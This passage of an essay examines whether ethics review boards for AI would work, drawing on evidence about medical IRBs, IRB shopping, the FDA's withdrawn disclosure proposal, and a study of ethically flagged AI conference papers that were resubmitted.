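Five of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed bar business-side staff from membership. Four of the five boards attached to institutions bar people who bring in research money. An AI board could exclude anyone whose pay depends on launches and let outsiders choose some of its members. These precautions seem sensible, but some of GAO's experts said there was a lack of evidence that the recommended practices lead to more ethical decisions or better protection.

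Finally, executives may treat the board's approval as proof that any later harm is the board's fault. American research institutions do seem to care where blame falls. Two experts and three IRBs told GAO that more institutions and sponsors could hand their reviews to independent boards without fear of liability after federal officials made clear that an institution would not be liable for violations caused by an outside IRB's review. This does not show that the institutions then became careless. A company can reduce the temptation to shift blame by making the executive who launches a product sign a statement of its remaining risks, and by keeping that executive responsible for them whatever the board decided.

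### Whether medical boards prevent harm

Medicine should be the best test of Blackman's claim, since IRBs have had binding powers for decades. Yet in 2008, *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* observed that countries were investing heavily in such committees while paying surprisingly little attention to whether they made research more ethical.

Later reviews of the evidence found the same gap. Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of how well IRBs function called for clearer expectations of ethics review and suggested that data on the risks participants actually experience would help, according to *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015). Nicholls and colleagues then searched more widely and found 198 studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014, none of which was a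 controlled trial.

Just over half of the 198 studies looked at committees' structures and procedures. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of decisions, but none defined these in a way that researchers could measure. Only seven involved people who had taken part in research, and only two followed anything over time. One group had difficulty getting ethical approval to follow up approved trials because it had not asked the trials' researchers for consent to read their ethics applications.

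GAO found that the two federal offices that inspect IRBs checked whether the boards followed the rules but had not assessed how well the boards protected people. The Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 inspections in the twelve years to 2021, reaching only about 5% of the boards it oversees. The FDA completed 1,599 and found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of them.

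GAO recommended that the two offices consult experts on how to measure the boards' effectiveness. It suggested auditing meetings, sending boards mock studies and surveying participants. The offices held meetings in 2023 and 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, though the government had adopted no new measure of effectiveness. In March 2025, *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies* still found no established way to evaluate the quality and effectiveness of research ethics committees.

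The boards could be preventing a great deal of harm without any feasible study detecting it, so the lack of a good measure does not mean that they have no effect. Almost all the research they might protect people from has to go through them, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Serious harm is also rare. Suppose that, without review, two in every 1,000 studies would seriously harm someone, and that boards prevent half of these cases. Researchers would need about 23,500 studies with review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

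It can be hard to tell even afterwards whether a board failed. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American sites compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies, all within the accepted guidelines. An eye disease that can cause blindness was less common in the lower-oxygen group, but more of those babies died. In 2013, federal officials found that the consent forms approved by the lead site's IRB had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. They then put enforcement on hold while they worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable".

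Better evidence that IRBs prevent harm would support having ethics review, but it would not show that their final authority is what prevents the harm. Every IRB reviewing federally covered research has the same protection from being overruled, so comparing them cannot show what that protection adds. The company boards that Hadley and colleagues studied differ in power, but they also differ in sector and in whether members are volunteers, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of power either.

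A large company could run a fairer test by randomly assigning moderately risky projects, excluding any that could kill someone, to binding or advisory review by the same board. A year later, auditors who do not know which type of review each project received would measure the harm. The company would have to include projects that teams withdrew or never submitted, since a veto might do the most good there or be easiest to evade.

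### Taking a rejected project to another board

A veto is less effective if a team can take the project to another reviewer. In American medicine, this is called IRB shopping, after the institutional review boards that review research. In 1998, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported hearing of a few cases in which researchers or sponsors who disliked one board's review had switched to another without telling it about the first. The report recommended requiring researchers and sponsors to disclose earlier reviews.

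The FDA asked for comments on such a disclosure rule in March 2002. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) stressed that the inspector general had not objected to seeking a second opinion, but was concerned that the second board would not know what had worried the first. In the earlier example, a harmful project with three independent chances had a 49% chance of approval. With disclosure, the later boards would at least know which concerns to examine.

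The FDA asked whether researchers should disclose approvals as well as rejections, and whether they should report that another researcher's board had rejected the same study. It worried that a board might defensively reject a good study because a well-known institution had done so. Disclosure would also be hard to enforce, because the FDA might never learn that an earlier review existed.

Some respondents had seen the problem themselves. Robert Nelson, who chaired the review committees at The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, described two studies his board had rejected, one of which was running at other institutions. According to Relias Media's *Under scrutiny*, Nelson had no assurance that the new board had heard his board's concerns. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline opposed making a rule without substantive evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. A gene therapy society feared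 that lawyers would use one board's rejection against an institution that had allowed the study.

The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006. Most of the 55 comments reported little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping, and many warned of extra work and delay, according to FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006). The Office for Human Research Protections also had no reason to think IRB shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that it either did not occur or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule.

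That conclusion rests on weak evidence. If shopping works, the second board never hears about the first, so its members will honestly report that they have not seen it happen. But supporters of the rule did not supply figures either, though the FDA had asked for them.

Since 2020, federal rules have required many studies at several institutions to use a single institutional review board (IRB), so a sponsor that finds a lenient board may need only that one approval. But sponsors that want an independent board have fewer to choose from. In 2021, two companies handled about 92% of the investigational drug research that independent boards reviewed.

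For AI, the nearest evidence is Nishi and colleagues' study of conference papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Among 47,893 submissions with 185,194 reviews, they found 2,498 flagged papers, and the annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They searched a publications database for later versions of the flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, and confirmed 446 by reading each pair. They then compared the part of each paper that had caused concern with the same part of the later version.

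Of the 76 papers with changes to their methods or procedures, 57 had changes to both, so authors who went beyond rewording tended to revise thoroughly.

These figures do not show what happens after an ethics board rejects a project. The conference may have turned down most of these papers for technical reasons, and in at least one case the reviewer who raised the ethical concern scored the paper higher than the other reviewers did. Without a comparison group of unflagged papers, the study also cannot show how many of the 76 would have changed anyway. But it shows that an objection can easily get lost when a project moves to new reviewers.

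The researchers approached 25 authors, and three agreed to an interview. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and called review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. Someone who believes that has an obvious reason to submit the same work elsewhere.

The disclosure rule that Nishi and colleagues recommend would avoid some of the FDA's difficulties. Authors would confidentially report the category of any earlier flag and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. A separate ethics reviewer could then examine the concern, while the paper's ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review or its scores. This should reduce the risk of a defensive rejection, but the rule still relies on authors to disclose the flag. Two other leading AI conferences publish rejected papers only if the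 authors agree, so later reviewers often could not check whether a paper had been flagged.
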